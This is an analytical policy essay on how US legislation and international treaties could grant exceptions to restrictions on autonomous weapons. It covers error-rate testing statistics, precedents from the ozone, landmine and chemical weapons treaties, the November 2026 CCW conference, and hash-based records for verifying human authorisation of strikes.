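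| Senate committee's text | The existing reviewers, by law | The weapon meets requirements set in law | None reported | Tests against criteria set in law | Incident reports and test details to Congress |

Under Slotkin's bill, the secretary has to grant each exception personally, so Congress knows whom to question if one goes wrong. The secretary's limited time would also keep the number of exceptions down. Barrett's amendment names the secretary but doesn't forbid delegation. Unlike the senior review, neither proposal requires several officials to agree. A secretary eager to field a weapon could therefore grant an exception against the advice of the department's own testers, if the other conditions were met.

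None of the three grounds for a waiver refers to time. A navy could describe almost any wartime need as urgent or extraordinary, and even "imminent threat" does not require it to show that the threat leaves too little time for a human decision. A drafter could ask applicants to state how much time they would have to decide, how many threats they expect and how many operators are available, or, if the problem is jamming, how long the weapon must work without a link. Officials could then use these figures to refuse a waiver where people would be fast enough.

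Slotkin's bill limits each exception to one year, which forces the department to reconsider it, but the bill doesn't limit renewals. A waiver could last ten years under Barrett's proposal, which would require the secretary to report its length.

Slotkin's bill is the only one of these proposals with an error standard that compares a weapon with people. The bill applies that standard to waivers for both formal development and fielding, and requires operational test results for each. But nobody can run operational tests on a weapon before developing it. The drafters could fix this by requiring a test plan for development waivers and test results for fielding waivers, as the directive does.

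Both proposals require an unclassified notice but allow a classified annex, which might hold all the test results. Slotkin's notice would have to cover more, including the weapon's intended area and period of use, the training of its crews and the measures against unintended engagements. Under both proposals, the five-day notice period begins after the secretary grants the waiver, so the weapon could be in combat before Congress hears of it.

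### What the prohibitions would cover

An exception matters only if the weapon would otherwise be illegal, and Slotkin's prohibition is narrower than it appears because it uses the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't require a person to approve each target. If an operator could watch the radar-hunting drone over a reliable link and call it off, the Navy might argue that the drone already had enough judgment and supervision. On that reading, it would need no waiver, and the error standard would never apply. Without a link, it would be much harder to show that the same drone met the supervision requirement.

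The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of the bill, says that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits" of letting AI make them. The bill applies that principle to launching nuclear weapons, for which the secretary may not grant an exemption. The merits do matter for other lethal weapons, because an exception depends partly on the machine making no more errors than people.

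Barrett's amendment leaves out supervision and covers only "offensive" lethal force, without defining the word. A ship's gun firing at missiles is plainly defensive, but the Navy could also describe a drone that destroys air-defence radars as protecting its pilots. If officials accepted that description, the drone would fall outside the prohibition and need no waiver.

Slotkin's bill refers to the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023, so a later revision would not change what the law requires. Barrett's refers to the directive by title alone, which would probably let the Pentagon change the legal standard by publishing a new version.

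The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the military intentionally uses an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to kill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. Beyer said that no machine should ever have the power to decide by itself to kill a person. But because of the word "or", oversight alone would be enough, and an operator can oversee a weapon that selects its own targets.

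For its first five years, this act would also make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. That would help if software had misread good data. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because an outdated satellite photograph would also meet the requirement.

### The Senate committee's rules and the final defence bill

The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier and includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force.

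The committee would still let the military use autonomous weapons. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, but would make the senior review, now a policy, a legal duty. Weapons would have to allow for supervision, include a way to stop an engagement, and keep records of how they selected targets. The first two requirements could rule out the future air-to-air missile that Horowitz describes, which would find its target in jammed airspace where nobody can overrule it. Unless the final law allowed a waiver, the Pentagon could no longer approve such a missile even if it passed every test.

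The committee would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work against realistic opponents, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust limits in the final version.

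The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December 2026, when it was still an unnumbered bill. The parts on procurement and research include standards for networked autonomous weapons used against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. These parts have no section on senior review or human judgment, but such rules would fit better among the general provisions, where Barrett wanted to put the amendment. It is unconfirmed whether the bill keeps the Senate committee's rules there.

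### How many trials the error standard takes

Before granting an exception under Slotkin's bill, the secretary would have to certify that the weapon is no more likely than trained operators to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent". The comparison would have to use the operators' documented error rate in equivalent work under equivalent conditions.

Suppose that operators make an error in 1% of cases and that the radar-hunting drone completes 50 trials without one. Even a drone with a 2% error rate, twice the operators', would have a 36% chance of doing the same. The bill does not specify how confident the secretary must be, so the secretary might certify the drone based on such a result.

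A common choice is 95% confidence. If the drone's true error rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers need enough trials to make that chance no more than 5% for a drone that is only just as bad as the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n is about 300 for a limit of 1% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. If errors occur, the testers need more trials to reach the same confidence.

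| Errors allowed | Trials to show a rate under 1% | Trials to show a rate under 0.1% | Chance that a drone with a 0.5% error rate passes the 1% test | Chance that a drone with a 0.1% error rate passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

The last two columns show the drawback of a short test for the Navy. With 300 trials and no errors allowed, a drone that makes half as many errors as the operators fails almost four times in five. Even a drone that makes a tenth as many errors fails about a quarter of the time. Allowing three errors in 775 trials gives a good drone a much better chance of passing without making it easier for a bad one to pass.

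Testers have to choose the number of trials and allowed errors before they start. If a manufacturer could repeat the 300-trial test after every failure without improving the drone, a drone with an error rate of exactly 1% would have more than a 20% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Live trials are expensive for a weapon that destroys itself, unless testers stop the attack just before impact. Simulation is far cheaper, but it tests the drone only against problems that the programmers thought to include.

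### Why the human error rate is hard to pin down

The statistics above require knowing how often trained operators make mistakes. But Iversen and DiVita found that the US Navy relied on guesses even for how long its crews' tasks take. Some weapons also have almost no human counterpart. For example, no person circles over a coast for hours waiting for a radar to switch on, so testers would have to decide whether a pilot hunting radars or an analyst studying recorded signals does "equivalent" work.

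Even a good study would measure the operators' error rate imprecisely. If they made 10 errors in 1,000 simulated attacks, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. To be confident that the drone's error rate is below 0.5%, testers would need about 600 trials without an error instead of 300.

A direct comparison with few errors is also easy to misread. Suppose operators make three errors in 300 trials and the drone makes none in 300. If both were equally prone to error, all three errors would still be the operators' about one time in eight. The result favours the drone, but it falls well short of 95% confidence.

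The choice between measuring errors per engagement and per friendly flight can matter more than the number of trials. The two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003 made up 18% of their engagements, but about one in 20,000 coalition sorties. A new weapon would need about 15 engagements without an error to show that it beat the first rate, and about 61,000 friendly flights without a shootdown to show that it beat the second. Slotkin's bill does not specify which kind of rate to use.

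The bill also counts as an error every result that the commander did not intend, regardless of the harm. Missing an enemy radar and hitting a hospital ship would both count. A drone could therefore make fewer errors than the operators but kill more civilians, if it missed fewer radars and struck more of the wrong ships. Drafters can prevent this by setting separate limits for missed targets and wrongful engagements.

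Finally, the standard is easier to meet when operators are overwhelmed. If they make errors in 30% of engagements during a saturation attack, nine trials without an error are enough to show that a weapon does better, and a weapon that errs 20% of the time could in principle qualify. It might be right to prefer that weapon during the attack, but officials should not then allow it on an ordinary day, when the same operators would make far fewer errors. An upper limit on wrongful engagements that applies however badly people perform would give civilians and friendly aircraft some protection in both situations.

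### Why a weapon may pass its tests and fail in combat

Trials provide less evidence when they resemble one another. Suppose testers fly the drone ten times in each of 30 settings. If it handles one coastline correctly on the first flight, it will probably do so on the other nine, because the software and surroundings are the same. With a correlation of 0.5 between flights in the same setting, a standard correction reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 55 independent ones. A test without errors would then show only that the error rate was below about 5%.

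The drone's average error rate also depends on the mix of conditions it flies in. Suppose it errs in 0.1% of attacks in clear conditions and 10% under jamming. If 5% of the test flights involve jamming, its average in testing is about 0.6%, below the operators' 1%. If half of its attacks in the war involve jamming, the average rises to about 5%.

An opponent will also look for the conditions in which the drone fails and create them. For instance, an opponent that learns which signals attract the drone could put a copy of an air-defence transmitter beside a clinic. Random trials measure how often a problem occurs by chance, but once the opponent finds a decoy that works, the drone may make the same mistake every time. The Department of Defense's directive requires tests against opponents who adapt. These can expose weaknesses, but they cannot produce a reliable error rate for tricks that nobody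 has invented yet.

Engineers will respond by changing the software, and each change can make earlier results less relevant. The Navy cannot repeat 300 live trials for every monthly update. It could rerun all the old cases in simulation and save live flights for the cases the change is most likely to affect. Slotkin's bill requires notice when a modification makes the system substantially different from the one in the waiver, but it does not clearly require the secretary to repeat the comparison with human operators before the military uses the new version.

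In a better test, the operators and the drone would receive the same recorded signals, and a separate team would design decoys without telling the manufacturer what they were. The testers would report results for each set of conditions instead of one average. If the drone did better than the operators over open coast but worse near fishing fleets or under jamming, the secretary could grant an exception for open coast alone.

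## Agreeing on exceptions between states

Suppose the radar-hunting drone passes its tests and its government grants an exception for open coast. A rival government doesn't see the test results. It learns only that its neighbour now has weapons that pick their own targets, and it may drop its own restrictive default in response. If states grant exceptions jointly, the rival can question the terms beforehand. But the navy then has to reveal more about the drone, and the rival it wants to deter may get a say in whether the navy can use the drone.

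### Four ways to grant an exception jointly

States can write a list of exceptions into the treaty. Every party then has them from the start, without applying for them or revealing anything. A list suits close defence against missiles, which many navies already have and nobody seriously expects them to give up. But states have to amend the treaty to cover a new kind of weapon.

States can vote on each application for an exception. A vote can deal with a weapon nobody foresaw, but governments may support their allies and oppose their rivals regardless of the evidence.

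A panel of independent technical experts can examine each application for an exception before the governments vote. Once the panel has published its advice, it is more embarrassing for a government to vote against the evidence. But the panel is useful only if the applicant lets it see the evidence, and a navy may refuse.

A state can notify the others of an exception and go ahead after a fixed period, say 90 days, unless one of them objects. This saves time on uncontroversial cases. An objection can either stop the exception, which gives every party a veto, or send it to a vote, in which case a rival can delay the exception but needs other states' support to block it.

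Three existing treaties use versions of these procedures for pesticides, landmines and poison gas.

### Methyl bromide: an exemption that shrank

Farmers used methyl bromide gas to kill soil pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes, but it damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on such chemicals, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical.

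The parties defined "critical" in 1997. A government requesting an exception had to find that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It also had to show that users were keeping emissions low, that existing stocks were insufficient, and that someone was working on substitutes. A committee of specialists reviewed each request and often recommended a smaller amount before the parties decided together.

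The United States received an exemption for 9,553 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, about 37% of what it had used in 1991. The exemption shrank every year, to 235 tonnes in 2016, after which the United States stopped applying. Governments had to apply again for each period, and the committee could point to farms that had already switched to alternatives.

In the first round, in November 2003, the parties could not agree on how much to allow, and they had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. They reached agreement partly by limiting new American production to 30% of the 1991 level and making growers take the rest from stocks.

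A separate exemption covers fumigating goods and packaging to stop pests from crossing borders. It is written into the treaty, has no limit on quantity and needs no application. Countries kept using roughly 10,000 tonnes a year this way, long after critical uses, which governments had to keep justifying, had fallen to a few hundred tonnes. This is a warning that use under a standing exception may not fall if governments never have to justify it.

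The comparison with weapons fails because military evidence is harder to publish safely. Anyone can run a trial on a strawberry field and publish the yield, but a navy would have to disclose its detection range, tracking time and number of operators to show that it has no alternative to automatic fire. An enemy could use those details to plan an attack.

The panel could still check some claims from public facts. In the earlier example, the ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it is 27.6 km away, so one flying at 900 m/s hits 31 seconds later. Photographs show the mast's height, and navies know roughly how fast their rivals' missiles fly, so the panel could accept that time is short without seeing anything secret. It would have much more trouble checking a claim that jamming will cut a drone's link, because the effect of jamming depends on classified equipment on both sides.

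The need for methyl bromide also shrank as chemists and growers found substitutes. Yearly renewals would not necessarily reduce the number of exceptions for fast defences, because the need for those defences may grow as missiles and drones get faster.

A smaller feature of the ozone treaty, its emergency exemption, would transfer well to an agreement on weapon autonomy. In an emergency, a government may use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide once it notifies the treaty's secretariat, and the parties judge afterwards whether the emergency was real. Ordinary requests took about two years from application to use, which is longer than a navy at war could wait.

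### Landmines: an undefined minimum and a lenient vote

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines but lets each party keep some for training people to detect, clear and destroy them. The number must not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Some negotiators said this meant hundreds or a few thousand, not tens of thousands, but the treaty sets no figure and nobody has to approve a state's choice. Finland, which has since left the treaty, kept about 16,500 after destroying the rest of its stockpile. Other states keep a few hundred or none, although training a deminer takes much the same effort everywhere. Some states have reported the same number year after year, which suggests they used few mines in training.

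The treaty has a stricter procedure for mines already in the ground. A party has ten years to clear them and can ask for extensions of up to ten years each. It has to explain the delay, describe the harm the mines are doing and present a plan. A small group of states analyses the request, and then the parties decide by majority vote.

In 2008, the first year of decisions, the parties gave more time to all 15 states that asked for it, and they have not refused a request since. One of the 15 was the United Kingdom, which had not begun clearing the minefields in the Falkland Islands. It got ten more years and finished in 2020, after a second extension.

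Governments might refuse exceptions for weapons more often than they have refused extensions for mine clearance, because refusing an exception keeps the weapon in storage. Refusing an extension would not clear any mines. It would only put a state in breach of the treaty and perhaps discourage it from cooperating. Joint approval of extensions was still probably more than a formality, since the analysis of requests probably improved the plans, and some states came back with shorter or more detailed ones.

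An extension also gives a state more time to reach the treaty's default, whereas an exception for an autonomous weapon moves a state away from it. Mines retained for training are a poor comparison too, because other states can count them and they never leave the training ground. An army that kept an autonomous mode "for training" could load it onto its whole fleet of drones overnight.

### Chemical weapons: a limit of one tonne

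The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits poison gas but lets parties have poisonous chemicals for purposes such as medicine, research and protection against chemical attack, as long as the types and quantities fit the purpose. No state may hold more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous substances, which include sarin and mustard gas. A state may make these substances in one small facility, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each, and in a few other places that have limits of 10 kilograms a year or less. States declare these facilities, and international inspectors visit them.

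A tonne of sarin could kill a great many people, but it is very little for an army. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that wanted a useful arsenal would have to far exceed the one-tonne limit and would need a plant that inspections and satellite images have a fair chance of revealing.

The convention's procedure for technical changes may be more useful to drafters than its quantities. A change recommended by the convention's 41-member Executive Council takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the question goes to a conference of all parties, which tries to reach consensus. If the parties still disagree after a 24-hour pause, they can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 1999, states used the 90-day procedure to remove the 30-day notice requirement for sending hospitals and laboratories tiny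 amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in diagnostic tests.

A treaty cannot usefully limit software by weight or number of copies, because a state can install one approved program on every drone with suitable sensors. Drafters can limit hardware instead. A ceiling on the launchers and interceptors around a base would work fairly well because they are bulky and expensive, but a ceiling on autonomous attack drones would not work if a state could own 100,000 remotely piloted drones and make them autonomous with a software update.

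| Treaty | Who decides on the exception | What happened | Why it does not transfer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, critical uses | All parties, after a technical review | American allowance fell from 9,553 to 235 tonnes in 11 years | Evidence of military need is secret, and the need may grow |
| Mine Ban Treaty, retained mines | Each state for itself | Some states kept more than 10,000 | Mines can be counted; copies of a program cannot |
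| Mine Ban Treaty, clearance deadlines | Majority vote | All requests granted | An extension leads back to the default |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, permitted amounts | The treaty, with inspections | A ceiling of one tonne for every state | Software has no quantity too small to matter |

### When keeping to the default pays

These procedures don't help if a state gains more by quietly ignoring the default than by applying for an exception. A simple repeated game shows when that is the case.

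Two rival states decide in every period whether to keep the default rule or break it by fielding prohibited autonomous weapons. A state gets 4 if it breaks the rule alone, 3 if both keep it, 2 if both break it and 1 if it keeps the rule while the other breaks it. In a single period, each state does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so both break it and get 2, although both would get 3 by keeping it.

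Repetition can change this, because the other state can retaliate. Let d be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with the present one. If d is 0.9, a gain next period is worth 90% as much as the same gain now. Suppose a breach goes unnoticed for k periods, and after that both states field the weapons permanently. Keeping the rule is worth

3/(1 − d)

while breaking it brings 4 for k periods and 2 from then on:

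[4(1 − d^k) + 2d^k]/(1 − d)

The first is at least as large as the second when

d^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5

If the rival detects a breach after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, d must be at least 0.84. The government weights the moment its rival finds out by d^k, so in this example it must care at least half as much about that moment as about today. If periods last three months and detection takes a year, a government that expected a decisive war within a few months would probably not meet this condition.

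An exception changes the payoffs. Suppose states allow each other automatic missile defence, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 3.4 because ships are safer. If nothing else changes, the condition becomes d^k ≥ (4 − 3.4)/(4 − 2) = 0.3.

| Periods before detection | Smallest d without the exception | Smallest d with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
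| 4 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

For any given detection time, the exception makes restraint easier to sustain, because a state that can protect its ships under the rule has less reason to break it. But an exception can also make breaches harder to detect. If every ship may lawfully carry an autonomous mode, a rival will take longer to notice one that also uses the mode to attack. If the exception lengthens detection from four periods to eight, it raises the required d from 0.84 to 0.86, and its benefit is lost. A good exception therefore has to be useful to its holder and easy for a rival to distinguish from a breach.

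The game is much simpler than a real treaty, which would involve dozens of states with different things to lose rather than two equal players. It also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. If one mistaken report permanently ended restraint, states would be foolish to rely on the arrangement, so a treaty needs a milder first response, such as suspending the exception while the two sides investigate.

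### Why rivals may tolerate defensive exceptions

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained why states that only want to be safe can still enter an arms race. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less secure and arm too. Jervis argued that this pressure is weaker when defence has the advantage over attack and when neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as they can with a fortress, which cannot be moved across a border.

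An exception limited to close defence fits this argument well. If a navy's guns can automatically shoot down missiles, a rival loses something only if it meant to fire missiles at that navy. The payoffs in the game reflect this, as the defensive exception made mutual restraint worth more. An exception for drones that hunt radars would probably make it worth less, because each side would fear losing its air defences in a surprise attack.

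Jervis also saw limits to the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without seemingly defensive anti-aircraft missiles to protect its troops from the Israeli air force. A fleet with excellent automatic defences can likewise sail closer to an enemy coast. Between nuclear powers, missile defences may threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit theirs in 1972.

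Software makes the two kinds of weapon harder to tell apart. The program that recognises a drone for an interceptor could, with different training data, recognise a truck for an attack drone, and a rival would see no change from outside. But a gun with a range of a few kilometres, bolted to a ship and linked to a radar that looks for objects in the air, cannot hunt tanks, whatever its software. Exceptions that depend on range, mounting and type of sensor would therefore reassure a rival more than exceptions that depend on the owner's promises.

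### What the parties decided in November 2026

No treaty yet sets a default that states could agree exceptions to. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was supposed to decide whether to negotiate such a treaty. UN secretary-general António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

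Governments arrived with very different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. According to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), their proposal did not specify any prohibitions but would have built on the elements the GGE agreed in September. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding document. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, compares these plans with the result.

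| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-state group | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal form is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

Under the adopted mandate, the GGE is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should carry them out. It is also to recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028. This mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, which required only a "set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research,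 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to write a text instead of a list of elements, but no state is obliged to accept it.

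Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By his account, Friday afternoon's draft included a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain, and later versions dropped the promise of a protocol. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still had the experts "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

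### Where the main governments stand

Russia did the most to hold up the conference. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions allowing any negotiations.

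The United States opposes a binding treaty. In a 2024 submission, it stated that humanitarian law already provides the framework of prohibitions for these weapons and that states should instead spell out how it applies. In its paper for the November conference, it added that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and follow it at once, without waiting for ratification. This argument is reasonable for technical guidance, which goes out of date quickly, but weaker for exceptions, because a state doesn't need an exception to a rule it can ignore.

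China's position is less clear. It abstained when a UN committee voted in October to call for negotiations, but the Guardian listed it among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. These positions may be compatible if China wants a narrow protocol. In a 2022 working paper, it defined unacceptable weapons by a combination of features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armed forces want such a weapon, and a ban that narrow would need hardly any exceptions.

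Accounts of the European positions conflict. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that France, Germany, Italy and Ireland were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, and that Britain did not join them. But the Guardian's report on the end of the conference, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, lists France and Germany with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that resisted a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. The same report describes European and NATO states, including Ukraine, as open to a protocol. France and Germany may have been willing to negotiate without promising to be bound by the result, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

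Turkey has been more consistent. It told the GGE in September that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument or serve as the basis for one, according to a United Nations transcript.

Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, according to Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, 130 countries favour a binding instrument and about a dozen oppose one. At the conference, the campaign recorded 98 states that supported negotiating such an instrument or were open to it, according to Jurist. By September, just over 70 states had said that the GGE's draft was a good enough starting point, up from 42 a year earlier. On any of these counts, opponents are a small minority that includes the largest military powers.

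### Going through the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can stop it from starting negotiations. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

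The vote is weaker evidence of support for a binding treaty than it looks, because the resolution referred only to an "instrument", which might be voluntary. It also sent the question back to the CCW, which works by consensus, so the five opponents could block a decision despite the 163 votes in favour. The Assembly's 2025 resolution was similarly cautious. Stop Killer Robots complained that it only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not set up new consultations.

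The Assembly could go further, as it has on other weapons. In 2013, it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. In 2017, a conference it had convened adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

Such treaties bind only the states that join. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them, and the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions bans. Campaigners hope that stigma would restrain these states anyway, but it would be weaker for an autonomous mode in an ordinary drone, because the drone looks the same as a remotely piloted one.

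People tend to overlook that a CCW protocol would have the same limit. The convention's parties have to adopt a protocol by consensus, but each then chooses whether to be bound by it. In May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, which was adopted in 1995. Russia could therefore let a protocol be adopted and never join it.

### What consensus would do to a system of exceptions

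Suppose the CCW's parties did agree on a protocol with a restrictive default, and kept consensus as the way to decide on exceptions. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the convention. If both joined the protocol, each would need the other's agreement to use an autonomous weapon against the other's forces, so neither would bother to apply for an exception.

Even in peacetime, unanimity among so many governments is hard to get. If each of 128 states had an independent 1% chance of objecting to an application, the application would have only about a 28% chance of succeeding. Real objections are not independent, since they come mainly from rivals and their allies, but those are also the states most likely to face the weapon.

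The effect of the rule depends on what happens when states fail to agree.

| Decision that requires consensus | Result of one objection | Probable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Granting an exception | The default applies | States stop applying and demand a long list in the treaty |
| Renewing an exception | It expires | A rival can switch off a working defence |
| Ending an exception | It continues | The holder can keep it forever |
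| Changing the treaty's list | The old list stays | New weapons have no exception, and old loopholes stay open |

Governments would foresee this during the negotiations. A navy that expected never to win an exception later would insist on getting it at the start, in the broadest possible terms. Others would do the same, and each could hold up the treaty until it was satisfied. The likely result is a default that sounds strict but has a long list of vague exceptions that nobody could remove later.

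Objectors can also block the procedure before anyone discusses the substance. In November, the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, before the conference, diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. A state that opposed an application for an exception could keep it from being discussed.

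A better procedure would borrow from all three older treaties. The protocol would list close defence as a standing exception, with physical limits that others can see, and require the parties to review the list every few years. A technical panel would assess other applications, using public facts where it could, and the parties would then vote, with a two-thirds majority needed to grant an exception. Each exception would end after a fixed period unless the parties voted to renew it. In an emergency, a state could notify the others and use a weapon for perhaps 30 days while they considered its application.

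If states vote on exceptions, a country with many allies could win approval for a doubtful weapon, and an isolated country could be refused an exception despite a good case. Publishing the panel's advice would expose such votes but not prevent them. A large power that expected to lose might leave the treaty or never join. For these reasons, the parties might let a state that loses a vote apply again with new evidence, without giving it a veto over other states' applications.

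The CCW could adopt such a protocol only by consensus, and Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate". A treaty from the General Assembly could include majority voting from the start, but probably without Russia, the United States and Israel, which are among the most active developers and users of these weapons. Supporters of a restrictive default therefore have to choose between a CCW protocol that the major powers might sign, with exceptions they wrote for themselves, and a separate treaty that could have tighter exceptions but would mostly bind other countries.

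Two rivals could also negotiate exceptions directly. American officials said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control over autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference. The United States and China could agree, for instance, that ships in the western Pacific may fire automatically at incoming missiles but not at crewed aircraft or launchers. Each could veto new exceptions, as under consensus, but only the two countries whose navies are most likely to meet would have to agree. Either could suspend the arrangement if the other broke it.

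## Checking compliance and keeping exceptions from spreading

If the United States and China agreed that their ships may fire automatically at missiles but not at crewed aircraft, neither could tell much about the other's compliance by looking at its ships, because the same gun can operate with or without that restriction.

### One drone, two levels of autonomy

Anduril's Altius drone poses the same problem. It can carry out an attack by itself, but Just Security reports that its operators make the final decision. An inspector who took one apart would find the same wings, camera and computer whether or not its owner still required operators to make that decision, because the difference might be only a software setting or an order to the crew.

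Gubrud and Altmann warned in 2013 that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch, and they thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no such option. They were more hopeful about catching a state while it developed the weapons, because effective ones need a lot of testing under autonomous control, which is hard to hide. Exceptions to a restrictive default weaken that hope, because a state with an exception for interceptors can openly test much of the software it would need for an attack drone.

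A government can check its own forces more easily than it can check a rival's. Its inspectors can read the code, watch the tests and question the crews, so the main obstacle is that the government may not want them to find a breach. When rivals inspect each other, they also have to protect their secrets.

### Sealing a record of each engagement

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards instead of searching weapons for hidden options. Suppose an operator orders an armed drone to fire at a truck. Their system would work roughly like this:

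1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key with an identity code. The weapon does not work without the keys.
2. When the operator selects the truck and gives the order, the console saves the video and data on the screen, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. A recorder computes a hash of this file, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit. It stores the hash with the time of the order.
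4. The console sends the hash to a second recorder on the drone, which also notes when the drone fires.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. The files stay with the state that owns the drone.
6. If another state claims that the drone chose the truck by itself, the owner hands over the file. The inspectors compute its hash again and compare it with the one they already have.

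A match proves that nobody has altered the file since the attack, and the two times show whether the order came before the shot. The file does not prove that the operator thought about the order, because someone who approves fifty targets without looking at them still leaves fifty valid records. The video would at least show how long each approval took, which might have settled the dispute over whether Israeli operators spent only 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions.

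If an enemy stole the inspectors' database, the times stored with the hashes would show how often each console fires. Gubrud and Altmann say the enemy would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. To avoid giving away the times, a state could combine a month's hashes and times into one code and give the inspectors only that. It could later prove that a particular record belonged to the month without revealing the others. That record would still show what the drone's camera can see and how its crew works, so a neutral panel, not the accuser, should examine it.

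The simplest way to cheat is to use weapons that have no recorders. Gubrud and Altmann would register every remotely operated weapon, but that is much harder now that one side can launch more than a thousand drones in a night. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its recorder, leaving only the console's file and whatever the drone transmitted before impact. Inspectors would have to count a missing record against the owner, because otherwise a violator's best defence would be to lose its records. This would sometimes be unfair, because honest armies lose records in war too.

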